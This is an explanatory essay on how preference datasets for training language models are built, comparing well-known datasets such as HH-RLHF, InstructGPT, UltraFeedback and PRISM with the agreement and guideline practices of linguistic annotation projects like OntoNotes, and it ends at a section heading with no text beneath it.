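# What preference dataset construction can learn from linguistic annotation standards

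## Preference data and linguistic annotation in brief

Preference data records which of two or more responses to the same prompt somebody judged better. Developers use it to train language models toward the answers people want, mostly where nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Linguistic annotation is the older practice of attaching labels to text (this word is a verb, this "it" refers to the company) so that linguists can study the patterns and programs can learn them. In both cases, a person's judgement about a text becomes a data point. Computational linguists have worried seriously since the mid-1990s about how far to trust such data points, and they have developed recommended practices in response. How much these practices would help the people who collect preference data is an open question.

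### How a preference pair trains a model

Suppose a user asks for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. One response opens "Golden swimmer, circling slow" and follows the rule throughout. Another opens "In circles bright, the goldfish glides" and breaks the rule with its first word. An annotator, the person or model that assigns the label, marks the first poem as better. The prompt, the two responses and that label make up one preference pair.

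The poems come from Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Lambert gave one model the request twice, once with the rule and once without it, so this label needed no human. Many pairs have no such rule to check. If both responses explain a tax form competently, somebody has to judge which is better. That judgement is relative because, as Lambert points out, both responses may be wrong and the chosen one is only better than the other. Annotators often mark how strongly they prefer it, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers commonly reduce the mark to a binary choice before training.

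To learn from such labels, a developer needs a rule that connects them to numbers. The usual choice, according to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a reward, r, and makes the probability that response A beats response B depend only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

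The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5. A reward gap of 1 gives about 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95.

A reward model is a second network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs the score r. Developers train it on preference pairs until the formula gives high probability to the recorded labels, then use reinforcement learning to push the language model toward responses that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses no separate reward model. It defines r as a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability under the language model and its probability under a frozen earlier copy, so fitting the formula trains the language model itself.

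The formula assumes a single scale of quality. If 73 of 100 annotators prefer the first poem, the fitted gap between the poems' scores is about 1, whether the other 27 were careless or liked the second poem more. Some labelling errors also have a larger effect than others. Training corrects the scores in proportion to the probability the model had given to the opposite label, so mislabelling an obvious pair shifts the scores up to twice as much as mislabelling a close one. Standard teaching covers these problems only briefly. In the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the chapter on human feedback has eighteen headings, and data quality, annotator disagreement and ambiguous preferences share one of them.

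### Where preference data stands in 2026

Training on preference pairs through a reward model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and developers now use other methods alongside it. In mathematics and programming, they can often reward a model for being right, because a program can compare the answer with a known solution or run the code. These verifiable rewards do not work for open-ended tasks such as writing a condolence letter. For such tasks, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a turn to rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria for a good response. A language model checks each criterion, and a program combines the results into one reward. This reward depends heavily on the quality of the checker.

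In AI feedback, a model takes over the annotator's job, sometimes following a set of written principles (Anthropic's Constitutional AI is the best-known case), and the output can still be a preference pair. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), developers can also convert rubric scores into preference labels and train on them with DPO. A rubric is much like a set of annotation guidelines for a model to read, so developers still have to work out how to write good guidelines when a model replaces the human annotators.

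It is hard to tell how much human preference data the leading developers still collect. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes most providers as heavily dependent on RLHF but notes that they disclose little about the process. Lambert considers the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models unknown, and adds that as of 2026 no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it.

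*Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for turning a raw language model into an assistant, shows how old labels can affect new models. Its developers kept an RLHF stage but commissioned no new annotation. They took prompts from a public preference dataset without training on its labels, and used an existing reward model to score every response. How carefully that reward model's training data was produced therefore affects the new model, though the new model's developers had no part in producing it.

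### A linguistic annotation project, step by step

The verb "drive" means one thing in "he drives a taxi" and another in "he drives me mad", and a program that translates or searches text does better if it can tell them apart. To learn the difference, it needs many sentences in which a person has marked the sense. In *OntoNotes*, Hovy, Marcus and colleagues (2006) describe how they were marking senses in a large body of English, Chinese and Arabic text. Their procedure includes most of the steps that later guides recommend.

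The work starts with a scheme, the list of labels an annotator may choose from. WordNet, a lexical database, lists 22 senses for "drive", and annotators had never agreed well on such fine distinctions, so a linguist merged the senses into broader groups. One group covers operating or travelling in a vehicle. Others cover forcing something into a position or state, putting energy into a cause, and making an object move fast by striking it.

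Annotation guidelines are the written instructions that tell annotators how to decide, including in hard cases. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2024), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, distinguish the scheme, which defines the labels, from the guidelines, which explain when to apply each one. The phrase "drive a nail" shows why a project needs both. A carpenter strikes a nail just as a golfer strikes a ball, yet the OntoNotes grouping puts "drive a nail" under forcing into position and "drive a golf ball" under striking. Without an instruction covering this case, two annotators could reasonably choose different labels.

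The project then pilots the instructions. Klie and colleagues advise choosing material with as many awkward cases as possible, and testing first with experts and then with the people who will do the actual annotation. The order matters because experts may rely on knowledge that isn't in the instructions. For its pilot, OntoNotes had two people annotate a sample of 50 sentences for each word. Annotators in a pilot should work independently, since agreement between people who have conferred is no evidence that the instructions are clear. Artstein (2017) writes that comparing several people's labels on the same text can improve schemes and guidelines, show where the text itself is ambiguous, and give a sense of the range of valid readings.

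The comparison measures inter-annotator agreement, which is how often different annotators give the same item the same label. Hovy and colleagues required 90% agreement. They also drew up a confusion matrix, a table showing which labels annotators confused with each other. If a word fell below 90%, the linguist revised and clarified its sense groups, and the test was repeated. The researchers looked for the cause of a disagreement first in the instructions, rather than outvoting the annotator.

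A word went on to full annotation only after it had passed. Another person then adjudicated, making a reasoned decision on each disputed item. In a related task, marking which expressions refer to the same person or thing, every passage was annotated twice and then adjudicated. On the first English batch, annotators matched the adjudicated result 91.8% of the time on average for ordinary cases. The last step is to release the data. Hovy and colleagues planned to publish 300,000 words of English newswire and 250,000 of Chinese in 2007. Klie and colleagues recommend that projects publish the disaggregated labels, meaning each annotator's own answers, alongside the final ones.

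Reaching 90% agreement meant giving up the finer sense distinctions. Hovy and colleagues report that annotators worked at least three times as fast with the grouped senses, and that a program trained on them reached 86.3% accuracy on verbs, 10% higher than before. But choosing among fewer senses is easier for both annotators and programs, so some of that gain may not come from cleaner labels.

Preference data projects can also be iterative. Lambert describes a typical contract with a data vendor in which the two sides agree on detailed instructions with corner cases, and the data arrives in weekly batches over about six weeks. The first batches serve for calibration, and a larger share of them is discarded. This process resembles that of OntoNotes, but the two use different tests, and a project could pass either one and fail the other. The buyer hopes to see the data visibly improving the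 model by week four or five, while Hovy and colleagues wanted two people to read the instructions the same way before the main work began.

### Reliability and validity

Annotation researchers took their vocabulary for data quality from content analysis, the branch of social science that codes newspapers and broadcasts into categories. Klie and colleagues define the main terms. An annotation process is stable if similar items get similar labels early and late in the project. Fatigue, practice, or a change in the guidelines can reduce stability. Researchers can check it directly by having one annotator label the same item on two occasions and comparing the results, which is called test-retest consistency. A process is reproducible if different annotators, working from the same documents, assign the same labels, and inter-annotator agreement measures this. Labels are accurate if they follow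 the guidelines and meet the project's goals. Researchers usually test accuracy against gold labels, which are set by experts or the project's designers and treated as correct.

Content analysts call all of these reliability. Validity is a separate question of whether the labels capture what the project set out to record. Projects cannot measure validity directly, so they measure reliability and use it as evidence for validity.

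The distinctions are useful when two measures give different results. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Rieser and Hovy (2023) consider annotators who disagree with each other but each give the same answer when asked again. These annotators are more likely to hold different and perhaps equally legitimate views than to be careless, and such differences are ordinary in preference data. If the same annotators had also contradicted themselves, the item would probably be very hard or ambiguous, or the work poor.

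Agreement can also hide shared errors. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, treat reliability as a precondition of validity, since annotators who contradict each other cannot all be right about one fact, but they warn that two observers may share a prejudice and both be wrong. This happens even in careful projects. Yu, Wu and Hovy (2008), in a later paper also titled *OntoNotes*, looked for word senses on which the annotators had agreed but were mistaken. They observed that large projects took special measures to deal with disagreements, but that no one had yet studied how to find agreed errors automatically. They used a sense-labelling program to pick out suspicious cases.

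In preference data, the more likely problem is systematic bias, where annotators share a tendency to favour a feature that the dataset was not meant to reward. Lambert lists length, formatting and flattery of the user among such features. If every annotator leans toward the longer answer, agreement will be high and the reward model will learn to favour longer answers. Random label noise, meaning errors unrelated to what the responses contain, is easier to detect because it causes disagreement.

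James (2026) concludes in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, that a project should publish evidence of validity alongside its agreement figures, such as examples of ambiguous cases or a comparison with an external reference. A word-sense project can use dictionaries for that comparison, but it is much less clear what a preference project could use to check judgments that one response is "better" than another.

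### How far the field follows its own standards

Quality control varies widely among text datasets, so the contrast between careful linguists and careless machine learning engineers is too simple. Klie and colleagues examined 591 papers that introduced new text datasets and recorded the quality control described in each. Of the 314 papers that reported human annotation or human validation, they rated about 25% as excellent, 45% as sufficient and 30% as subpar. The subpar papers reported no agreement figure, validation, manual inspection or error rate, and at most combined several people's labels.

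| Practice | Share of papers with human annotation that report it |
|---|---|
| Inter-annotator agreement | 52% |
| A validation step after annotation | 41% |
| A pilot study | 22% |
| Repeated rounds of annotation and revision | 22% |
| Training for annotators | 18% |
| An estimated error rate | 18% |
| Control questions with known answers | 9% |

The figures for settling disagreements are also poor. Among the papers that had labels to settle, 34% used a majority vote and 14% had someone decide case by case. In 46%, the method was unclear or missing. A majority vote aggregates labels by a fixed rule that treats every annotator as equally reliable. Probabilistic aggregation estimates each annotator's error pattern from the data and weights the labels accordingly. Klie and colleagues found only three datasets that used it, one of them just to filter out spammers. They also mention a paper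 in which a simple vote gave better results, so lack of awareness may not be the only reason the method is rare.

Projects that did check their work often checked too little of it. TACRED is a dataset of relations between entities such as people and organisations. Its creators' check of 300 examples led to an estimate that 6.7% of the labels were wrong. Other researchers later checked every example and put the figure at 23.9%.

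The survey has limitations, most of which its authors acknowledge. They took the papers from Papers With Code, a website that relies on volunteers to list datasets, and kept only those from leading venues, so they expect the results to make the field look better than it is. On the other hand, teams that ran a pilot but didn't report it are counted as not having run one, which could make the field look worse. A single researcher labelled all the papers, in repeated passes that took over 100 hours, so there is no inter-annotator agreement to report. The authors say the line between "excellent" and "sufficient" is loose, but they are more confident in the "subpar" label.

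The sample also misses most of the corpora that the Linguistic Data Consortium distributes, including much of the expert-built work in the OntoNotes tradition. Most of the sampled papers date from 2018 or later, and crowdworkers were the most common annotators. This matters for any comparison with preference data, because the survey is a better guide to annotation practices in recent dataset papers than to those of the classic annotation projects.

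Klie and colleagues acknowledge that only a few studies have looked closely at how each practice they recommend affects quality, time or agreement. Their own survey counted which methods projects used but did not measure the effects. They call the methods good practice because respected books recommend them or because many projects have adopted them. About a fifth of papers report a pilot study, so support for that practice comes mainly from the books. Training has better support. Klie and colleagues cite a 2011 meta-study by Bayerl and Paul, which found that agreement rises as annotators get more and better training. This is evidence about reliability, and well-trained annotators can still agree on a wrong answer.

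## How the widely used preference datasets were made

Anyone who collects preference data must decide, as the OntoNotes team did, who will label, what labelers should read first, and what to do when two of them disagree. They must also decide how to produce the texts, which do not exist until a model writes them. The teams that built the best-known public datasets answered these questions very differently, often with cost in mind.

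### Annotators who stand in for the researchers

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes OpenAI's attempt to train a model to write better summaries of Reddit posts. In earlier work on training with human comparisons, the annotators liked the resulting summaries, but the researchers thought them fairly poor. To try to close that gap, OpenAI's researchers defined a good summary by their own judgement. They hired annotators because they could not make enough comparisons themselves.

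Their procedure was much like that of a linguistic annotation project. The researchers first compared many summaries, hired a few people to do the same, and discussed the disagreements before drafting instructions for a larger group. They recruited this group through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling firms, Scale and Lionbridge. Recruits did a paid training round on a shared set of comparisons, and for some of these they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and later fired the weakest performers.

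The instructions listed six qualities (essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style) in rough order of importance, with a note that there were no firm rules for trading one against another. Before seeing the post, annotators wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which brought out ambiguities they might have missed once they knew the story. They then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. The summaries came from several versions of the model, from simple baselines and from the Reddit users themselves.

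Most comparisons received only one label. About 10 to 20% of each annotator's questions came from a shared pool, which let OpenAI measure how often annotators agreed. Where there was enough overlap, taking the most common of three labels raised agreement with the researchers' own choices from 72% to 77%, but the researchers still preferred to label more comparisons instead. They also checked for drift over time, which relates to what annotation researchers call stability. Most batches included some comparisons between one fixed model's summaries and the Reddit users' own, and the model's share of wins stayed roughly constant. This is evidence that the group's average judgment was stable, though individual annotators could still have changed their minds.

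InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, extended this approach from summaries to almost any written request. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe hiring about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale after a screening test. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked several responses to the same prompt, and the researchers compared these answers with their own. Candidates also replied to delicate prompts, and the researchers scored the replies out of seven. OpenAI wanted a team that could recognise sensitive speech about a broad range of topics and cultural groups, but could not legally hire by demographic group, so it asked candidates which ones they felt able to judge. The researchers used soft cutoffs of 75% agreement and a writing score of six, and made the final choice by judgement.

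Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group of annotators without the screening test, and its members agreed with each other slightly more often than the screened annotators did. This suggests that the screening did not inflate agreement within the team, even though it favoured people who already agreed with the researchers.

Each annotator ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, and could declare ties. A ranking of four responses gives up to 6 preference pairs and a ranking of nine gives up to 36, but pairs from the same ranking are not independent evidence. When the researchers shuffled the pairs from all prompts together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, so they processed all the pairs from one prompt together. The training set had about 33,000 prompts. Customers trying an earlier version of the model wrote four-fifths of them, and annotators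 wrote the rest.

OpenAI asked the annotators labelling InstructGPT's training data to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it reversed the order. The long excerpt printed in the paper comes from the final evaluation instructions, so a team that uses it as a template for preference data will adopt different priorities from those used to label the training data.

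### Crowdworkers who follow their own intuitions

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic made HH-RLHF ("HH" stands for "helpful and harmless"). Anthropic's researchers largely let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The researchers hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would make this as good a use of effort as building a smaller dataset with more checking.

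Workers chatted with a model through a web page that showed two responses at each turn. They picked one, and the conversation continued from there. For the helpfulness data, workers asked for advice or help with a task and chose the more helpful response. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the more *harmful* response, so a developer has to reverse those labels to train a harmless model. Workers marked the strength of each preference on an eight-point scale. Anthropic dropped the pairs with the weakest preferences and treated all the others as equal. This left about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. The responses came mostly from Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter models.

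The workers were mainly Americans with a "master" qualification on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and others came from Upwork. Early on, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. Anthropic chose whom to keep by reading their conversations, assuming that people who write well and raise interesting subjects are also good judges of responses. It did not filter workers by agreement, and when the researchers checked afterwards, workers had matched the researchers' choices only about 63% of the time.

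Anthropic explains in an appendix why it did not use the usual method, in which researchers prepare gold labels for a small set of items, send those items to every worker, and have several people label some of the others. Anthropic tried having workers review each other's conversations. But the more sophisticated a conversation became, the harder it was to choose between the responses, so workers who took on difficult subjects often got lower agreement scores. Filtering by agreement could have removed the people Anthropic wanted. The models also kept changing, which made judgments from different weeks hard to compare.

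This is a good objection to ranking annotators by raw agreement, but it has much less force against OntoNotes' use of disagreement to find and fix unclear instructions. Anthropic's theory about good writers is less convincing than its objection. When the researchers compared workers' performance as reviewers with their own spot-checks of those workers' conversations, the two matched poorly. The reviewing scores were noisy, so this weakens the theory without refuting it.

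Workers on HH-RLHF saw basic written instructions when they opened the task, and for the helpfulness task they could follow a link to a longer page of worked examples. In one example, a user asks what a flight from Dallas to Atlanta costs. Anthropic called an exact price a terrible response, because the model could not have known it, and preferred a response that admitted this, gave a rough estimate and recommended a search engine. Anthropic also discussed difficult cases with its regular workers on Slack.

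The longer page asked workers to check specific factual claims and to be very suspicious of web links, though the researchers did not expect much fact-checking. They report that workers often preferred responses with links that did not work, so putting a rule in the guidelines was evidently not enough to make people apply it.

### Language models as annotators and assistants

Human labels were too expensive for many academic and open-source teams. For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to do all the labelling. They gathered 63,967 prompts from six public datasets and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, respond to each. To guard against systematic bias before labelling began, they included models of different sizes from the same family in the pool. They wanted each family's recognisable style to appear in both good and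 bad answers, so that a reward model would not learn to treat the style as a sign of quality.

GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The researchers gave it a written description of each score, showed it all four responses at once to keep its scoring consistent, and asked it to explain every score. Most of this is ordinary practice in linguistic annotation, except that there was no second annotator. Any bias GPT-4 has therefore affects the entire dataset, and GPT-4 was also one of the 17 models whose answers it scored. To train a reward model, the researchers averaged the four scores into one. Lambert describes a simple way to make preference pairs from such ratings, by matching the highest-scoring response with a randomly chosen lower-scoring one.

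*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) is a safety dataset from Peking University, labelled by human annotators with help from GPT-4. Models wrote 77.6% of its prompts, which were meant to invite harmful answers, and three small models built on Meta's Llama wrote the responses. The team employed 28 full-time annotators with experience of labelling text for commercial language models. For each question and answer, GPT-4 proposed labels with an analysis, which an annotator saw before making the decision. Annotators then compared two responses separately for helpfulness and safety, and also gave an overall preference.

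Separate questions about helpfulness and safety can have different answers. In one published example, a user asks how to break into a government database and both responses comply. The first is labeled more helpful and the second safer. If there had been only one question, the label would have depended on how much weight the annotator gave to helpfulness and to safety.

Ji and colleagues gave their annotators a detailed handbook. Annotators were to judge helpfulness first by accuracy, then by the amount of relevant information, and then by how well the response followed instructions. If two responses contained the same information, they were to prefer the shorter one. They could withdraw items that needed expert knowledge, items whose responses were almost identical, and items where the choice depended on personal taste, as it may in creative writing.

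Finished batches went through three inspections. GPT-4 first checked 20% of the labels, and any batch in which fewer than 80% passed was sent back. Human inspectors then sampled 10% and required 85% to pass. Finally, the researchers sampled 5 to 10% and required more than 85% consistency with their own standards. They used GPT-4 for the first inspection because human inspectors had been the main bottleneck in an earlier project.

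No other early dataset described here had such elaborate checks on its labels. Ji and colleagues credit the combination of people and GPT-4 with making the labels more consistent, and they may well be right. But the annotators had all read GPT-4's advice, so their judgments were not independent, and GPT-4 also did the first inspection. Some of the consistency could therefore come from GPT-4's influence at both stages. Removing matters of taste also leaves items on which people are more likely to agree.

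### Users who judge answers to their own questions

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, is a public website for ranking language models, described in *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). Any visitor can type a prompt and read responses from two anonymous models, then vote for one, declare a tie or mark both as bad. The site chooses the models and reveals their names only after the vote (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). Visitors get no training and no definition of "better". Chiang and colleagues asked for comparisons instead of scores because they thought it would be difficult to hold so many people to one grading standard. By January 2024 they had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) put the total at over 3 million votes.

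Users write their own prompts, so the same pair of responses seldom gets a second vote. The site pools votes by model and fits the Bradley–Terry formula with one score for each model, whereas a reward model would score each response. With thousands of votes per model, careless clicks largely cancel out. A developer who trains on individual votes loses much of this protection, because each preference pair depends on one anonymous click. Many of those pairs are also close calls, since the site matched models of similar strength to rank them efficiently. The site's quality control mostly targets abuse. Chiang and colleagues filtered out conversations that revealed a model's identity and devised a statistical test for internet addresses with unusual voting patterns.

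PRISM also collected people's opinions of responses to their own prompts, but recorded who those people were. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers from 75 countries through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. The participants included British and American samples designed to match the census on age, gender and ethnicity. They first answered a survey about their backgrounds, their values and how they thought an AI model should behave. The researchers then asked each participant to hold six conversations: two on any subject, two on something important to them, and two on a subject that divides people in their community.

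Up to four models from a pool of 21 answered the opening message. Participants rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", without seeing the underlying score of 1 to 100, and continued talking to the model they had rated highest. The researchers told the models to keep their responses to 50 words or fewer, partly so that length would not sway the ratings. They did not define a good response for participants or merge ratings from different people. Each rating is linked to the participant's profile under a pseudonym. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that a slider takes more effort than a simple choice and produces noisier answers, and that a score of 70 may mean different things to different people.

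PRISM sought out subjective disagreements, whereas annotators for Peking University's PKU-SafeRLHF could withdraw items that were matters of taste. High agreement would be a reasonable goal for PKU-SafeRLHF, but in PRISM it would suggest that the researchers had missed the differences they were looking for.

### Newer collections

NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets went back to human annotators, and HelpSteer2 used several for each item. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) reports that HelpSteer2 has 10,679 prompts with two responses each, rated for five attributes on a five-point scale. The rating guide reproduced in *HelpSteer2* (2024) defines the points in words. For correctness, a 4 means that the response is complete and contains nothing false or misleading, while a 2 means a mixture of right and wrong. OpenAI had mostly avoided the expense of collecting several ratings per item in 2020. A follow-up,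 *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), offers human-annotated preferences across a wider range of tasks and languages. Lambert names HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3-Preference as the largest recent human preference datasets released for models.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) examines how preference collection fits into the rest of training and concludes that existing methods cannot teach a model certain preferences at all. The researchers then collected Community Alignment, a dataset designed to help developers represent a broader set of views, though the paper does not argue that a model should adapt to every preference.

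SynPref-40M is much larger than any of these. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes it as a mixture of 40 million preference pairs, 26 million of them curated, assembled in two stages. People supervise for quality, and language models under human guidance extend the judgements to the rest. At one minute per pair, one person would need more than 200 working years to read the curated part, so human annotators influence the data mostly through the models they guide.

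### The choices side by side

| Dataset | Annotators | Guidance | Responses | Answer format | Labels per item and how the team combined them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summarization (2020) | Contractors who met a threshold for speed and agreement with researchers | Six qualities in rough order of weight | Several model versions, baselines and Reddit users | Nine-point confidence scale | Usually one |
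| InstructGPT (2022) | About 40 contractors who passed a screening test | Detailed instructions; helpfulness first in training data | OpenAI's own models | Ranking of four to nine responses, with ties | 6 to 36 pairs from each ranking |
| HH-RLHF (2022) | Crowdworkers chosen for the quality of their conversations | Mostly their own intuitions, plus worked examples | Anthropic's own models | Eight-point scale, reduced to a binary choice | One, from the person in the conversation |
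| UltraFeedback (2023) | GPT-4 | A description of every score | Four models from a pool of 17 | 1 to 5 on four aspects, with reasons | One score per aspect, then an average |
| LMArena (from 2023) | Any visitor | No grading standard | Two anonymous models | A, B, tie or both bad | One vote, pooled into a score for each model |
| PRISM (2024) | 1,500 paid participants with recorded profiles | No definition of a good response | Up to four models from a pool of 21, then two responses from the favourite | Slider with a hidden score of 1 to 100 | One, kept with the participant's profile |
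| PKU-SafeRLHF (2024) | 28 full-time annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions | Handbook with ordered criteria and examples | Three small Llama-based models | Separate choices for helpfulness and safety, plus an overall choice | Sample inspections of each batch |
| HelpSteer2 (2024) | Several people per item | A description of every score | Two per prompt | Five attributes on a five-point scale | Several |

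The table does not show who wrote the prompts. In HH-RLHF, LMArena and PRISM, the person who asked the question also judged the answers. That person knows what they wanted but may enjoy being flattered. Lambert mentions a question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether somebody else should judge the answers for that reason. InstructGPT mostly had somebody else judge them. Ouyang and colleagues concede that an annotator who has only the prompt may misread what the customer intended.

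This choice also affects which linguistic practices a project can borrow. Two annotators can read the same Reddit post and judge the same summaries, just as two OntoNotes annotators could read the same sentence, and an adjudicator can settle disagreements by rereading the text. But a second person cannot easily tell whether an LMArena visitor got the answer they hoped for. The second person can check facts, but on questions of taste or need they would be giving a new opinion, and an adjudicator would have no clear grounds for overruling the visitor.

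The teams also controlled quality at different stages. OpenAI focused on choosing and training annotators, then accepted most of their labels without a second opinion. The Peking University team inspected the finished labels. Cui and colleagues worked on the scoring instructions and the mix of responses. The OntoNotes team checked both its instructions and its finished labels, but its annotators were choosing a word's meaning from a short list, whereas a pair of chatbot responses can take several minutes to read and check.

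### What is still in use, and what companies do now

Models far weaker than today's wrote the responses in the datasets from before 2025, but researchers still train on these datasets. *Suan* (2026), a study of safety training, uses 50,000 pairs from HH-RLHF along with a version of PKU-SafeRLHF. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) uses the same two sources to train models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. *PRISM-X* (2026) uses PRISM to fine-tune models for individual users. These are research experiments, so they are weak evidence about what commercial developers use.

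Reusing labels can change what they mean. For *Suan*, the researchers built preference pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF's safety labels for individual responses instead of the annotators' direct comparisons. Mixing datasets can combine labels based on different standards, and the Bradley–Terry formula has no term for which standard a label reflects. Cui and colleagues trained their main reward model on UltraFeedback, OpenAI's summarization comparisons, Anthropic's helpfulness data and a Stanford dataset called SHP. The model therefore learned from contractors whom OpenAI had trained to share its researchers' standard, from crowdworkers who followed their own standards, and from GPT-4.

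Much less is public about the data behind current commercial models. Lambert calls the collection of human preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF, and reports that professional workforces produce the data for the most popular models. A smaller contract with a data vendor costs around $500,000, and the default terms often forbid the buyer from releasing the data. Companies can also collect preferences inside their products, as OpenAI did when it showed ChatGPT users two responses and asked which was better. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a company trains on such choices or only uses them to compare models.

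Companies also keep buying new data because a preference dataset becomes less useful as models change. Preference pairs tend to work best when the responses come from the model in training or a closely related one. Meta reported collecting preference data for Llama 2 in 14 stages. Lambert adds that much of the other spending on human data now goes to writing prompts and to tasks at the limit of what models can do. Recent instructions for preference projects are hard to find, and Lambert still uses the set that OpenAI published for InstructGPT in 2022 as an example.

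## Deciding whether annotators apply a standard or report their own view

Crowdworkers on HH-RLHF matched the choices of Anthropic's researchers about 63% of the time. That is a bad result if Anthropic wanted workers to choose as its researchers would, because they got more than a third of the pairs wrong. If it wanted to know what the workers themselves found helpful, the figure mostly shows that their opinions differed from the researchers'.

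Before writing guidelines, hiring annotators or measuring agreement, a project team has to decide whether annotators will apply a standard or report their own views. Applying a standard requires detailed instructions and a way to correct annotators who depart from them. If the team wants to find out what people think, it needs the right sample of people and a neutral question, and "correcting" their answers would ruin the data. The decision is hard to make afterwards because a finished file of A-or-B labels looks the same in both cases.

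### Prescriptive and descriptive annotation

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) named the two options in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. In prescriptive annotation everyone applies one written standard, while in descriptive annotation everyone reports their own view. A social media company that wants a filter to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive annotation, and a researcher studying how people differ over hate speech needs descriptive annotation. Röttger and colleagues don't rank the two, but they object to datasets that follow neither approach consistently, because the labels then neither apply a consistent rule nor give a usable picture of opinion. One hate speech dataset they reviewed had eleven detailed criteria, but some left annotators to decide for themselves, for example, whether a post used a "problematic" hashtag.

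They also ran an experiment in which 60 crowdworkers in the UK, in three groups of 20, labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful. The second group said whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines and disregarding their own feelings, as instructed. The third group answered the same question as the second but had only a one-sentence definition.

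| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures chance-corrected agreement, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. It is low for the first group, despite 74% raw agreement, because most labels fell into one category, so random labels in the same proportions would agree about two-thirds of the time.

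The third group is the most relevant to preference data. Its members had a definition, yet they agreed with each other no more than people giving personal opinions did, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. A request to pick the "more helpful and honest" response is much closer to a short definition than to detailed guidelines, so annotators probably respond to it with their own opinions too, whatever the project intended.

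The experiment probably exaggerates the gap, because the researchers chose only posts on which earlier annotators had split two to one. It also measures only reliability, not whether the definition of hate speech was good.

Both options have drawbacks. Prescriptive guidelines always leave gaps, and someone has to choose the standard, though outsiders can read it and object. Descriptive annotation needs dozens or hundreds of people per item to represent a population. Röttger and colleagues mention a toxicity study that had 641 annotators but only 15 posts. It is also hard to tell a careless click from a sincere minority opinion.

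### The same choice in alignment data

Two years later, some of the same researchers applied the distinction to the data used to train chatbots. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) adds a second decision, whether to ask annotators about quality in general or about named qualities such as honesty. The two decisions together give four kinds of dataset.

| | Quality in general | Named qualities |
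|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | OpenAI's summarization data, which asks for the best summary and explains at length what a good one is | OpenAI's WebGPT, a question-answering model whose annotators got a video and detailed instructions |
| Descriptive | Chatbot Arena, which asks only which response is better | HH-RLHF, which asks about helpfulness and harmfulness |

A general question can reveal qualities the designers hadn't thought of. But it doesn't record why people preferred a response, and it may encourage them to rely on shortcuts such as length. Kirk and colleagues admit that the boundaries are imperfect, and HH-RLHF's place in the table is debatable because the longer instructions told workers quite firmly what not to reward. Kirk and colleagues also found a 2019 OpenAI paper on summarization that described the evaluation of summaries as subjective and then, on the same page, treated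 disagreement as noise that more labels might average out.

*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer example. Seven experts spent about a year producing Arabic and English data, including some 5,400 preference pairs, to fit a framework drawn from Islamic ethics, theology and law. Sencar, Beka and colleagues state that the data does not represent the range of opinion among Muslims. However, the framework requires answers to report recognised scholarly disagreements, so a prescriptive standard can call for several points of view.

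Their training results are mixed. In blind comparisons on 150 new prompts, experts preferred a model trained on the team's example answers in 51.3% of judgements and a baseline in 14.4%. Adding the preference pairs produced a smaller advantage, 28.0% against 20.9%, which could have been chance. The pairs set the team's curated answers against answers the experts had rejected, so the model may have learned little from them that it hadn't already learned from the examples. Evidently, a clear standard doesn't guarantee that preference labels will add much.

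### Three roles for an annotator

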